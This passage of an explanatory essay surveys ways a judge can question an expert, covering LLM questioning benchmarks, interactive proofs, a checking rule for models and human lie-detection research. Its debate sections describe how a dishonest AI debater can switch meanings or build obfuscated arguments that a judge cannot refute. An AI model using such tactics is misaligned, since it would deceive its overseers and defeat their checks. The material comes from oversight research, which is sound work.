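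The models also tended to stop asking too early. For 12 of 14 models, conversations with a poor first question but a good second one ended with enough information almost as often as those that started well, with a gap of five percentage points or less. This suggests that it is more important for a judge to keep asking than to find the perfect opening question. On medical problems, the order of questions also mattered. Whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic, for example, determines which examination should come next, and models that asked in the wrong order gave worse final answers even when they eventually collected every fact.

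Choudhury and colleagues tried to improve models' choices without retraining them. Their method, BED-LLM, plays Twenty Questions in four steps:

1. The model lists things that the target could be, and the method discards any that conflict with earlier replies.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. The method estimates the expected information gain of each question, using the model's own predictions of how an answerer would reply for each possible target.
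4. It asks the question with the highest gain, and starts again.

The researchers tested the method on six models, with 100 targets in each of three categories. It raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points compared with simply telling the model to ask an informative question. The GPT-4o results show which steps mattered.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
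|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote each question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Picked from the candidates by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Most even split of the possible targets | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Highest information gain, without discarding conflicting targets | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Highest information gain, full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The method in the fourth row used the same formula for information gain as the full method, but the model's list included targets that earlier replies had already ruled out. For animals and things, it did worse than using no formula. Such a calculation is only as reliable as the list of possibilities it uses. Comparing the first two rows shows that GPT-4o was better at recognising a good question than at writing one straight away.

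The Battleship study separates asking good questions from using the replies. One player, the Captain, has up to 15 yes-or-no questions and 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. The Captain's partner can see the ships and answers the questions. Grand and colleagues recorded 126 games among 42 people, then had language models play as Captain. Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, asked questions that could tell it nothing new 18.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. When a program scored several candidate questions and asked the one with the highest information gain, those rates fell to 0.2% and 1.2%.

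Yet the better replies improved the models' accuracy in hitting ships, on a scale from 0 to 1, by less than 0.03. When the program also worked out where the ships probably were and decided when to ask and when to shoot, Llama's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, higher than GPT-5's unaided 0.72. Its win rate against the human players rose from 8% to 82%. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in Twenty Questions, where stronger models identified the target more often than weaker ones when given the same finished conversation. A judge can therefore ask an excellent question and still learn little if she doesn't work out what the reply implies.

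All of these tests are closer to clarifying than to probing. The answerer knows the missing fact, and the questioner wants to learn it. A judge of an expert's answer wants to know whether the answer is true, which the expert may not know himself. The judge can use the same formulas, but success at Twenty Questions is only indirect evidence that a model would be good at catching a surgeon's wrong answer.

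### When the reply rates are wrong

The formulas also require reply rates, which are hard to obtain outside games. In Battleship, a program can generate thousands of boards and count how many would produce a yes. Nobody has a similar count of how often mistaken surgeons say that they read the scan. If the patient believes the rate is 30% and it is really 60%, a yes will raise her confidence from 50% to 73% when it should raise it only to 57%, even if the surgeon is sincere.

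Small errors in predicting the answerer's replies may not matter much when the aim is only to choose a question. BED-LLM still worked when the questioner and answerer were different models, which made the questioner's predictions somewhat inaccurate. But the answerer in that experiment was trying to help, and it did not change how it replied in response to the questions.

Once a dishonest surgeon realises that patients trust surgeons who have read the scan themselves, he can claim to have done so even if he hasn't. If he learns to pass the question 80% of the time, as often as surgeons who are right, and every false recommendation comes from someone like him, the likelihood ratio becomes 1. The expected information gain falls from 0.19 bits to zero, so the question no longer helps the patient. She cannot tell from the conversation that this has happened. If she keeps using the old rates and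 he passes three such questions, she will be 95% confident in his recommendation when she should still be only 50% confident.

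## Choosing questions for a dishonest answerer

The patient's best question stopped working once the dishonest surgeon learned to pass it as often as surgeons who are right. Any question can fail this way if it works only because liars usually reply differently. A judge facing an answerer who adapts needs questions that will often expose a false answer no matter how the answerer replies. Computer scientists have studied such questions since the 1980s and have found them for a surprisingly wide range of mathematical claims.

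### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, an answerer with unlimited ability tries to convince a judge with limited ability that a claim is true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, calling the answerer the prover and the judge the verifier. The judge does not trust the answerer and has time only for fairly short calculations, but she can toss coins. Her questioning policy must have two properties:

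- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest answerer can convince her, at least with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no answerer can convince her, except with a small probability.

Completeness guarantees a high true acceptance rate, and soundness guarantees a low false acceptance rate. Soundness holds against every strategy an answerer could use, so the judge doesn't need to know how a dishonest answerer behaves.

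A standard example concerns graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if rearranging the dots of one, with the lines still attached, can produce the other. Suppose the answerer claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. To check this by trial and error, the judge might have to try every way of matching their dots, and with twenty dots there are about 2.4 quintillion ways. She can ask questions instead:

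1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She scrambles it by relabelling its dots at random.
3. She shows the result to the answerer and asks which graph she started from.
4. If he is wrong, she rejects the claim. If he is right, she repeats the test with a new coin toss.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and an able answerer gets it right every time. If they are isomorphic, both graphs produce the same scrambled copies equally often, so the copy contains no information about the coin. The answerer can only guess, with a half chance of being right each time. His chance of guessing right in all of ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and in all of twenty it is about one in a million.

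A colour-blind judge could use the same method on a friend who claims that two socks that look identical to her are different colours. She puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks him whether she swapped them.

These are seed questions, because the judge already knows the answers. A competent liar can pass ordinary seed questions, but he can reliably pass these only if the claim is true. Someone who sincerely but wrongly believes that the graphs differ will fail as often as a liar, so the judge doesn't need to know whether the answerer is lying or mistaken. Passing one question has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the judge starts at 50% confidence, the expected information gain from one question is 0.31 bits, and a liar can't reduce it by changing tactics.

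The coin toss has to stay secret here, since an answerer who saw it would pass every time. But in 1986 Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that if a judge can verify a type of claim with secret coin tosses, she can also verify it with public ones by asking different questions.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

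The method turns a claim into a series of statements about polynomials, which are formulas such as x² + 3x. Two different polynomials of degree ten agree for at most ten values of x. If the answerer offers a false polynomial and the judge tests it at a value chosen at random from a thousand, the test will miss the error at most 1% of the time. Rewriting the claim this way makes a single error show up at almost every value, so one random question will probably find it.

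### Two answerers who cannot communicate

A judge can do more with two answerers than with one if they cannot communicate while she questions them. Suppose they claim to know how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The judge picks a border at random and asks the first answerer for the colours of the two countries it separates. She then picks one of those countries at random and asks the second answerer for its colour. She rejects the claim if the first answerer gives both countries the same colour or if the two answerers disagree.

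A single answerer could bluff by naming two different colours for any border the judge asked about, then repeating one of them. The second answerer can't do this because he doesn't know which border the judge chose, so his replies amount to one fixed colouring of the whole map. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border in his colouring has the same colour on both sides. When the judge picks that border, the first answerer must either name the same colour twice or contradict his partner about at least one of the two countries, so the judge catches them at least half the time. On a map with 50 borders, each round has at least a 1 in 100 chance of exposing a false claim, even if the two answerers agreed on a story beforehand.

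Daniel separated the two accusers for the same reason, but his question would have failed if they had agreed on a tree. The map judge can still catch answerers who have agreed on a story, because any story they choose breaks a rule somewhere, and she has a known chance of checking that spot.

For a small map, the judge could ask to see the whole colouring. A second answerer matters more when the evidence is too long for anyone to read. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that two separated answerers can convince a judge of any true claim in the class NEXP, which includes claims whose shortest known proofs are exponentially long. They combined separation with the polynomial method because, on a map with trillions of borders, random checks would almost never find a single border with the same colour on both sides.

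More recent work suggests that the second answerer does add something. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes a paper by Adam Bouland and colleagues that, together with earlier work, answers a question from his 1989 thesis. The answer is that if everyone involved could consult a certain imaginary black box, several answerers could prove some claims that one could not. This doesn't settle what happens without the box, since the same paper describes a box that would stop a single answerer from proving some claims that he can prove in reality.

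### An evidence rule for fallible judges

These theorems assume that the judge never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues allow for a judge who sometimes misreads a record or gets a sum wrong.

One version of their conference example has ten sessions. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists 100 requirements. Ten are for availability, one for each session, and are met if its speakers and room are free at the scheduled time. The other 90 rule out clashes, with one requirement for rooms and one for speakers for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant records and compares them with the originals. A schedule with even one conflict therefore has at least a 1 in 100 chance of failing each check she carries out correctly, whatever the model replies.

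The rule for turning passes into evidence uses two numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim will pass a check that the judge carries out correctly, which is 0.99 for the schedule. The second, c, is the lowest chance that she carries out the check correctly. Together they give

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This is the highest chance that a false claim will pass the check as she actually performs it, pessimistically assuming that the claim passes whenever she makes a mistake.

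The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. If a check fails, the judge rejects the claim. She accepts when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest false acceptance rate she will tolerate, and she rejects if she runs out of rounds first.

With δ at 0.05, she needs the evidence to reach 20. Suppose she carries out 90% of checks correctly. If a correct check catches a false claim half the time, q̄ is 0.55 and each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.82. Five passes bring the evidence to 19.9, so she needs six. If a correct check catches a false claim only 1 time in 100, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.009, and she needs 332 passes.

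Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this rule. The first is a soundness theorem. If the claim is false, the probability that the judge ever accepts it is at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. In the proof, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who never gets better than fair odds. In each round, it grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise falls to zero, so on average it doesn't grow. A gambler who starts with £1 at such odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, because otherwise he would come out ahead on average.

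The theorem holds even if the model adapts each reply to everything that has happened so far. But the judge must be reliable enough in every situation the model can create, including when it words its replies to confuse her. A success rate averaged over many people and checks does not show that she is reliable enough in each of these situations.

The second theorem, on completeness, gives a lower bound on the chance that the judge accepts a true claim. Let a be the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply, and suppose that the judge would reach the threshold in K rounds, within her limit, if every check passed. If a and c are the same in every round, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)^K. The table shows the results of both theorems when δ is 0.05 and the model always replies adequately.

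| Chance that a correct check catches a false claim | Passes needed if c = 0.9 | Guaranteed true acceptance | Passes needed if c = 0.99 | Guaranteed true acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6 | 53% | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 5 | 16 | 19% | 14 | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 32 | 3% | 29 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 332 | almost 0% | 302 | 5% |

The guaranteed acceptance rates for true claims are minimums, and the real rates may be higher because a judge's mistakes will sometimes let a true claim pass. Still, if an organiser gets 99% of checks right and makes 302 random checks, the guarantee is only that she will accept at least 5% of good schedules. She would do better to check all 100 requirements once, which would show whether the schedule is good if she made no mistakes. Random checks save work only when each one has a good chance of finding the error.

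### Mixing random checks with follow-up questions

If an organiser follows up whatever looks suspicious, a dishonest model can draw her attention to parts of the schedule that have no conflicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that before each round she set a probability of asking about a randomly drawn requirement. Otherwise, she asks a question based on the conversation. She doesn't tell the model how she chose the question.

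If she makes a random check with probability λ, and a correct random check catches a false claim with probability ρ, then

q = 1 − λρ

This formula assumes the follow-up questions never catch anything. When only a fifth of the checks on the 100-item list are random, the number of passes needed at 90% reliability rises from 332 to 1,663. The follow-ups may expose a bad schedule much sooner, but they can't strengthen the guarantee without a proof of how often they catch a false claim when the model is trying to misdirect the judge.

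### One large check or five small ones

Some claims have a random check that spreads an error the way polynomials do. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large matrices takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose a model outputs matrix C as the product of matrices A and B. In a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, the judge makes a random list of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by the list, then multiplies A by the result. She also multiplies C by the original list. If C is correct, the two results match.

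If C contains a wrong number, one position in the random list determines whether that number enters the calculation. Whatever is in the other positions, at most one of this position's two possible values, zero or one, can hide the error. The test therefore catches a false claim at least half the time, even if only one number in the grid is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues use this test to compare one large check with five small ones on 20-by-20 matrices. In the large check, the judge multiplies A and B herself, which catches every error if she does it correctly. In the small checks, she runs Freivalds' test five times with the same total effort. The goal is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

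| Review | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five Freivalds tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Five is the only number of tests that meets both requirements. With four, the bound on false acceptance is too high, at 6.5%, and with six, the guaranteed rate of true acceptance falls below 90%.

But the result depends on numbers that Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Their formula for human reliability includes a "cognitive load" for each check, which they set at 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each small test. The five tests together are therefore treated as less than a third as demanding as the multiplication, although they involve three-quarters as many arithmetic operations. If its load were set at 0.10, the multiplication would also meet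 both targets, with at most 3.4% false acceptance and at least 96.6% true acceptance. The example shows that several small checks can be better than one large one, but not that they are better for real people.

The evidence rule is also hard to apply outside mathematics and record-keeping. A patient has no complete list of requirements that a correct diagnosis must meet, so she can't calculate how often a wrong diagnosis would pass her questions. Even the conference organiser learns only that the schedule matches the records, which may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not use the rule in the simulations where they had one model question another.

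### Cross-examining an earlier copy

When a judge cannot list everything that might be wrong, a debate gives her a second expert who can look for the error. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is false. A debater who knows which one can ask the judge to consider only the half that contains it, then half of that, and so on. After about ten rounds, the judge needs to examine only one step. If both debaters have unlimited ability, debate can in theory lead a judge to the right answer for any problem in PSPACE.

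*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes an attempt at OpenAI in late 2019 to make this work with people debating physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could avoid being caught by being ambiguous. In one problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

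If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't mean the tub overflows. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could wait to see which step the honest debater attacked, then choose the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but the judge often had trouble following.

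Barnes and colleagues proposed solving this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it cannot tailor its reply. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever step that answer makes false. If its answers differ when the question is repeated, he shows the judge the contradiction.

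The rules limited questions and replies to 200 characters each. A debater could ask a question about ten times and choose which reply to show the judge. The judge saw only the quoted exchange, so the rest of the questioning took none of her time. A copy might refuse to commit to a claim, but the honest debater could then quote the refusal if the opponent later relied on that claim.

A person can't be saved as a copy the way an AI model can, so for human debates Barnes and colleagues suggested giving each debater a partner who leaves the room. The partner later sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version.

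The method works because neither copy can adjust its story to what the other has heard, which is also why two separated answerers are less able to fool a judge than one. In theory it brings the same gain as separating two answerers, extending debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Barnes and colleagues also thought it helped in practice, but they did not measure by how much. A judge without a second debater could take a language model back to an earlier point in a conversation and question it there, but she would have to notice the ambiguity herself.

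### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination still depends on the honest debater knowing where the error is. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often avoid defeat with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. This is now called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and offers two supporting claims: it has no factor below some chosen size, and it has no factor above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor lies, and the example assumes that neither debater can find the factors. If he guesses, his opponent splits the range he chose in two, and he has to guess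 again. He will almost certainly end up disputing a claim about a range that contains no factor, and his opponent will be right about that range.

Questioning an earlier copy does not help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the factors are either. He can tell every copy of himself to deny that any given range contains a factor, and the copies will never contradict each other. The only way to expose him is to find the one false denial.

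The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting every long argument, because an honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. A dishonest opponent can then insist that the argument contains a flaw while admitting that he can't locate it. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater defending a complicated argument and another saying it must contain a mistake. Nearly every step she examines will be correct in either case.

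Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge, since a list of denials looks quite different from a proof that a test works. They were more worried by their physics debates, because they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The debater chose a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. He argued that the claim was true and that it implied the answer, then defended the claim in the same way. Eventually he was either defending something true or had collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

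Honest arguments on the same questions were not much easier to judge. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two of them, and each had more than 20 steps while still far from complete. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

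### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond to this problem by changing what the second debater has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the first debater has to show that his estimates are wrong. The first debater is the prover and the second is the estimator:

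1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The prover chooses one claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives new probabilities. She gains points if his new estimates differ from the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
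5. They continue until the remaining claim is small enough for a human to judge. The prover then gains or loses points according to how far the last estimate was from the human's verdict.

Suppose the prover claims that a hard-to-factor number is prime and supports this by claiming each of ten ranges contains no factor. The estimator runs the quick test and learns that one of the claims must be false, but he can't tell which. He gives each claim a 90% probability of being true but gives zero probability to all ten being true, so he still rejects the prover's answer.

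The prover now has to bet against one of the estimates. Suppose a human can check the range she chooses. If she bets that 90% is too low an estimate of the chance that the range has no factor, she gains 0.1 points when it has none and loses 0.9 when it has one. She can't locate the factor either, so she gains nine times in ten and breaks even on average. Not knowing where the flaw is, which protected the dishonest debater before, now keeps the prover from profiting.

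Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there exists an estimator that limits what any dishonest prover gains on average and needs not much more computing power than the prover. The proof gives no practical way to build this estimator, because the construction uses the true answers. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step, so the prover can break an argument into only a few pieces at a time.

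An honest prover can succeed only if she can answer every smaller claim that comes up and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 version corrects the error.

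Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a stable argument in which two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a sceptic would have to discredit a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten essential steps is less stable, with a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance of error in the whole proof. The difference grows at each level of the debate. Over five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed average score is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 at every step, but 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. Training a model on a reward that small would take a very large number of debates.

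The protocol rejects a correct answer if the honest prover can't find a stable argument for it, but false answers still lose on average. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could have a computer check proofs and use the estimator for less precise evidence.

The guarantees of prover-estimator debate also apply to averages over many questions, whereas the evidence rule of Zhang and colleagues limits the chance of accepting each false claim. Prover-estimator debate is therefore a way to reward models for correct answers during training, but a patient could not use it to learn how likely a particular recommendation is to be wrong.

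## Experiments on interviewing liars

A patient cannot prove how often a dishonest surgeon's answers would convince her, but psychologists have measured how often liars' answers convince judges. In a typical experiment, some people lie and others tell the truth, and judges who don't know which is which decide whom to believe.

Judges with no special method detect lies only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges and found that they were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They accepted 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so a judge's belief that someone is honest is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15.

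Asking questions does not necessarily make judges more accurate. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of three decades of his experiments, Levine describes a "probing effect": people who hear a speaker answer questions are more likely to believe the speaker than people who hear the same statement without the questioning, but they are no more accurate. A patient might trust her surgeon more after watching him answer questions, whatever he said. *Active Deception Detection* (2014), a review by Levine, concludes that just asking questions works about as well as watching, while using evidence or seeking a confession can work much better.

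Judges also pay attention to the wrong things. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). This can mislead someone judging an expert, because an honest expert may fumble an awkward question that a practised liar may answer smoothly.

### Questions that help and questions that mislead

Levine and his colleagues tested whether better questions could raise accuracy. They interviewed students who had played a trivia game and had a chance to cheat while the experimenter was out of the room. Judges watched only interviews with students who denied cheating, some of whom were lying.

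*Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports six studies of this kind. In the first three, well-chosen questions brought accuracy above 70% for both students and experienced judges. In the fourth and fifth, the questions made federal investigators, but not students, less accurate than chance. The sixth compared three sets of questions, and accuracy ranged from 32% with the worst set to 73% with the best.

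Buckley and Fränz (2016) reprint the questions in *Deception Detection*. In the first set of six, the interviewer asks whether the trivia was difficult, whether teamwork mattered, whether the student is surprised to have done better than other groups, and how the student explains this success. The last two questions are "Did cheating occur when I left the room?" and "Why should I believe you?"

The third set has nine questions and requires far more detail. The student must describe the game, say which answers were right and explain how he or she knew each one. The interviewer also asks what happened while the experimenter was away, what the student's partner will say about cheating and what should happen to a cheat. All three sets include a direct question about cheating, so that question alone cannot explain the difference.

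When asked how they knew an answer, an honest student can give the real reason, but a student who copied it has to invent one. An honest student who is asked "Why should I believe you?" has nothing to remember and no obvious way to reply. In Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014), Levine says that bad questions can make honest people appear guilty.

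Buckley and Fränz showed the same interviews to 52 military officers from 23 countries. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements in both studies. The studies define "experienced" slightly differently. Officers counted as experienced if conducting interviews or interrogations had been a regular part of their job.

| Judges | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, experienced | 29% | 64% | 72% |
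| Levine and colleagues, students | 39% | 67% | 73% |
| Buckley and Fränz, experienced | 35% | 57% | 73% |
| Buckley and Fränz, others | 37% | 53% | 66% |

Experience made little difference. Half of the students in each set were lying, and a judge who was right 32% of the time on the first set could have reached 68% by reversing every verdict. The replies contained information about who was lying, but judges interpreted it backwards.

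These results come from only twelve students, two liars and two honest students for each set of questions, and Buckley and Fränz reused the same recordings. If one of the two liars in the third set happened to be unconvincing, accuracy would rise whatever the interviewer asked. The replication shows that very different judges react similarly to these twelve students, but it is weaker evidence that the questions would work as well on another twelve.

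In a later replication, *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023), 81 South Korean university students judged English-language interviews with Americans. Their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 65%, depending on the questions. Levine suggests that non-native speakers may rely more on how a person behaves than on the finer points of what they say, which might explain why the best questions helped these students less.

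### How much confessions contribute

Interrogators usually choose their own questions and can press for a confession. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, let experts do both. In the first experiment, one expert interviewed 33 students and correctly judged all of them. In the second, five experts conducted 89 interviews and in 87 of them (97.8%) correctly judged whether cheating had occurred.

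*Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes how the first expert questioned students in interviews of about four minutes. He asked how they knew their correct answers and how someone might have cheated. He told them he would interview their partner next, and asked what the partner would say. He also threatened an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad.

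Only four of the 33 students had cheated, and all four confessed. Nobody confessed falsely. The expert could therefore have scored 100% by believing everyone who didn't confess, so the experiment gives no evidence that he could recognise a liar who kept denying the cheating.

In the second experiment, cheating had occurred in 40 of the 89 cases, and the experts obtained confessions in 34 of them, again with no false ones. Accepting every confession and believing everyone else would have given the right verdict in 83 interviews, or 93.3%. The experts got 87 right, four more. If they accepted every confession, they caught at least four of the six cheating cases in which nobody confessed. That is impressive, but six cases are too few to show how well experts can detect a determined liar.

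Levine and colleagues also showed recordings to students, who were right 79.1% of the time in the first experiment and 93.6% in the second. If the recordings included the confessions, students in the second experiment could have expected almost exactly the same score by believing everyone who did not confess. They may have recognised confessions without being any good at recognising lies.

A judge who can get honest confessions needs little other skill, but real experts may be less willing to confess than students in an experiment. A student who admits to cheating at trivia loses much less than a surgeon who admits to recommending an operation for the fee. Pressing for confessions can also produce false ones. Russano and colleagues write that interrogators raise this risk when they shut down claims of innocence, play down the seriousness of an offence or bluff about evidence. The first expert's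 remark about cheating for money comes close to playing down the offence. None of the honest students confessed falsely, but their interviews were short and about a game, so this is weak evidence about long police interrogations.

### Why liars give less detail

Most methods that don't depend on confessions use differences between what liars and honest people say. For example, liars tend to give less detail. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) reviews two ways of scoring statements for the kinds of detail that real memories contain. On both, honest adults scored on average about 0.55 standard deviations higher than liars. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 61% of statements correctly.

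Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which liars gave less detail than honest participants, even though they had nothing to invent. Everyone carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about why they did it. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so the liars could answer truthfully. Researchers used to say that liars give less detail because they find it hard to invent, but that can't explain this result. Liars often choose to keep their stories simple, because each extra detail is something an interviewer might use against them.

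A liar who knows what interviewers look for can change tactics. The meta-analysis *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021) supports the prediction that honest people include more details an investigator could check than liars do. But the difference was smaller when interviewees had an incentive to appear credible, as a dishonest expert normally does.

### Unanticipated questions and separate interviews

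Liars often prepare for an interview by guessing the questions and working out their answers. An unexpected question is supposed to make them invent a reply that fits everything they have already said. The extra mental effort should make that reply shorter, vaguer or less consistent than an honest person's.

The method looks most promising with two liars who can be questioned separately. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, found only 20 published studies of what lying groups say, 13 of which used separate interviews. Honest groups tend to rely on memory and tell the interviewer everything they can. Separating liars is not enough to expose them, because they agree on a simple story beforehand and their statements are often as consistent as those of honest groups.

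The first section mentioned a study of pairs who said they had eaten lunch together. Lying pairs contradicted each other more than honest pairs did, but only on questions about places and times, not on general questions such as what they did in the restaurant. The pairs rated the questions about places and times as less expected, so they had probably not agreed on answers beforehand.

Liars can also prepare to be questioned separately. Vernham and colleagues describe an Al Qaeda training manual, found by British police in 2000, that tells members to rehearse answers to likely questions and to keep to the cover story even when interrogators show them evidence. If interrogators say that another member has revealed something, members are to agree with it and add nothing. An interviewer who stays close to the rehearsed answers will find them highly consistent.

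The evidence is weaker for lone liars describing their plans. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, 77 students planned to install either a virus or a harmless presentation program on a university computer. A supposed member of the IT staff stopped them and asked about their plans. Those planning to install the virus used the presentation program as their cover story. Both groups gave longer answers to unanticipated questions, but the liars' answers were no less detailed or plausible than the honest ones.

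### Interviewers and readers

Most research on unanticipated questions measured the answers afterwards. Parkhouse and Ormerod wanted to know whether the interviewer notices any difference during the interview.

Sixty students in Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment crossed a university campus to collect boxes from a remote building. Another 60 only read the instructions and looked at a map, then had five minutes to prepare a story about having done it. Ten psychology doctoral students each interviewed 12 people. They began with five general questions, then asked five more of one type:

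- general questions that the interviewees might have anticipated;
- unanticipated questions about planning, such as what they would have done if they couldn't get in through the main door;
- unanticipated questions about places and times, such as where the boxes were in relation to the door, or a request to describe the whole task in reverse.

The interviewers were right 54% of the time overall, no better than chance. In a second experiment, 111 visitors to a university open day read transcripts of the last five answers. The table shows how often each group believed honest people and liars.

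| Type of question | Interviewers: true acceptance | Interviewers: false acceptance | Readers: true acceptance | Readers: false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | 75% | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Planning | 60% | 60% | 58% | 42% |
| Places and times | 75% | 45% | 67% | 30% |

With the anticipated questions, interviewers believed liars slightly more often than honest people. With questions about places and times, readers were right 68% of the time, clearly better than chance. Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that unanticipated questions seem to help only with judgements made after the interview.

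The gap between interviewers and readers is less clear than this suggests. Interviewers who asked about places and times were right 65% of the time, almost as often as the readers. But the interviewers' figure comes from only 40 interviews, so it could easily be luck, while the readers made 222 judgements of that type. The experiment therefore leaves open whether these questions help interviewers. It does show that the type of unanticipated question matters, since the planning questions didn't help interviewers and helped readers only a little.

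Readers may still have an advantage. Many interviewers said they relied on cues like nervousness or eye contact, which a transcript leaves out. Those who gave more reasons based on what the person had said were somewhat more accurate, although this explained only 5% of the variation in accuracy. A patient might therefore judge her surgeon's answers better if she wrote them down and read them later, or she could give them to someone who wasn't in the room.

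The experiment also casts doubt on the usual explanation of the method. Liars rated the difficulty of the interviews at 4.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.3 for honest people. But the unanticipated questions were harder for both groups by about the same amount. An interviewer who treats hesitation over an unanticipated question as a sign of lying may reject honest people.

### The dispute over cognitive interviewing

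Unanticipated questions are part of a wider "cognitive approach", which also includes making the interview more demanding and encouraging people to say more. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) combined studies of this approach and reported 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

*A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* (Levine, Blair and Carpenter, 2018) reanalysed the data and found a much smaller advantage. Levine and his colleagues objected that some of the comparison studies had unusually poor results and that some data were unreliable. The original analysis had also mixed two kinds of accuracy. In some studies people decided who was lying, and in others a statistical procedure sorted the interviews using scores researchers had given the transcripts. Parkhouse and Ormerod report that when Levine and his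 colleagues separated the two, the statistical procedures were right 78% of the time and people 62%.

The 62% figure is the relevant one for a judge who has to make up her own mind. It is better than 54%, but she would still be wrong more than a third of the time. The 78% figure suggests that the answers contain more information than people manage to use.

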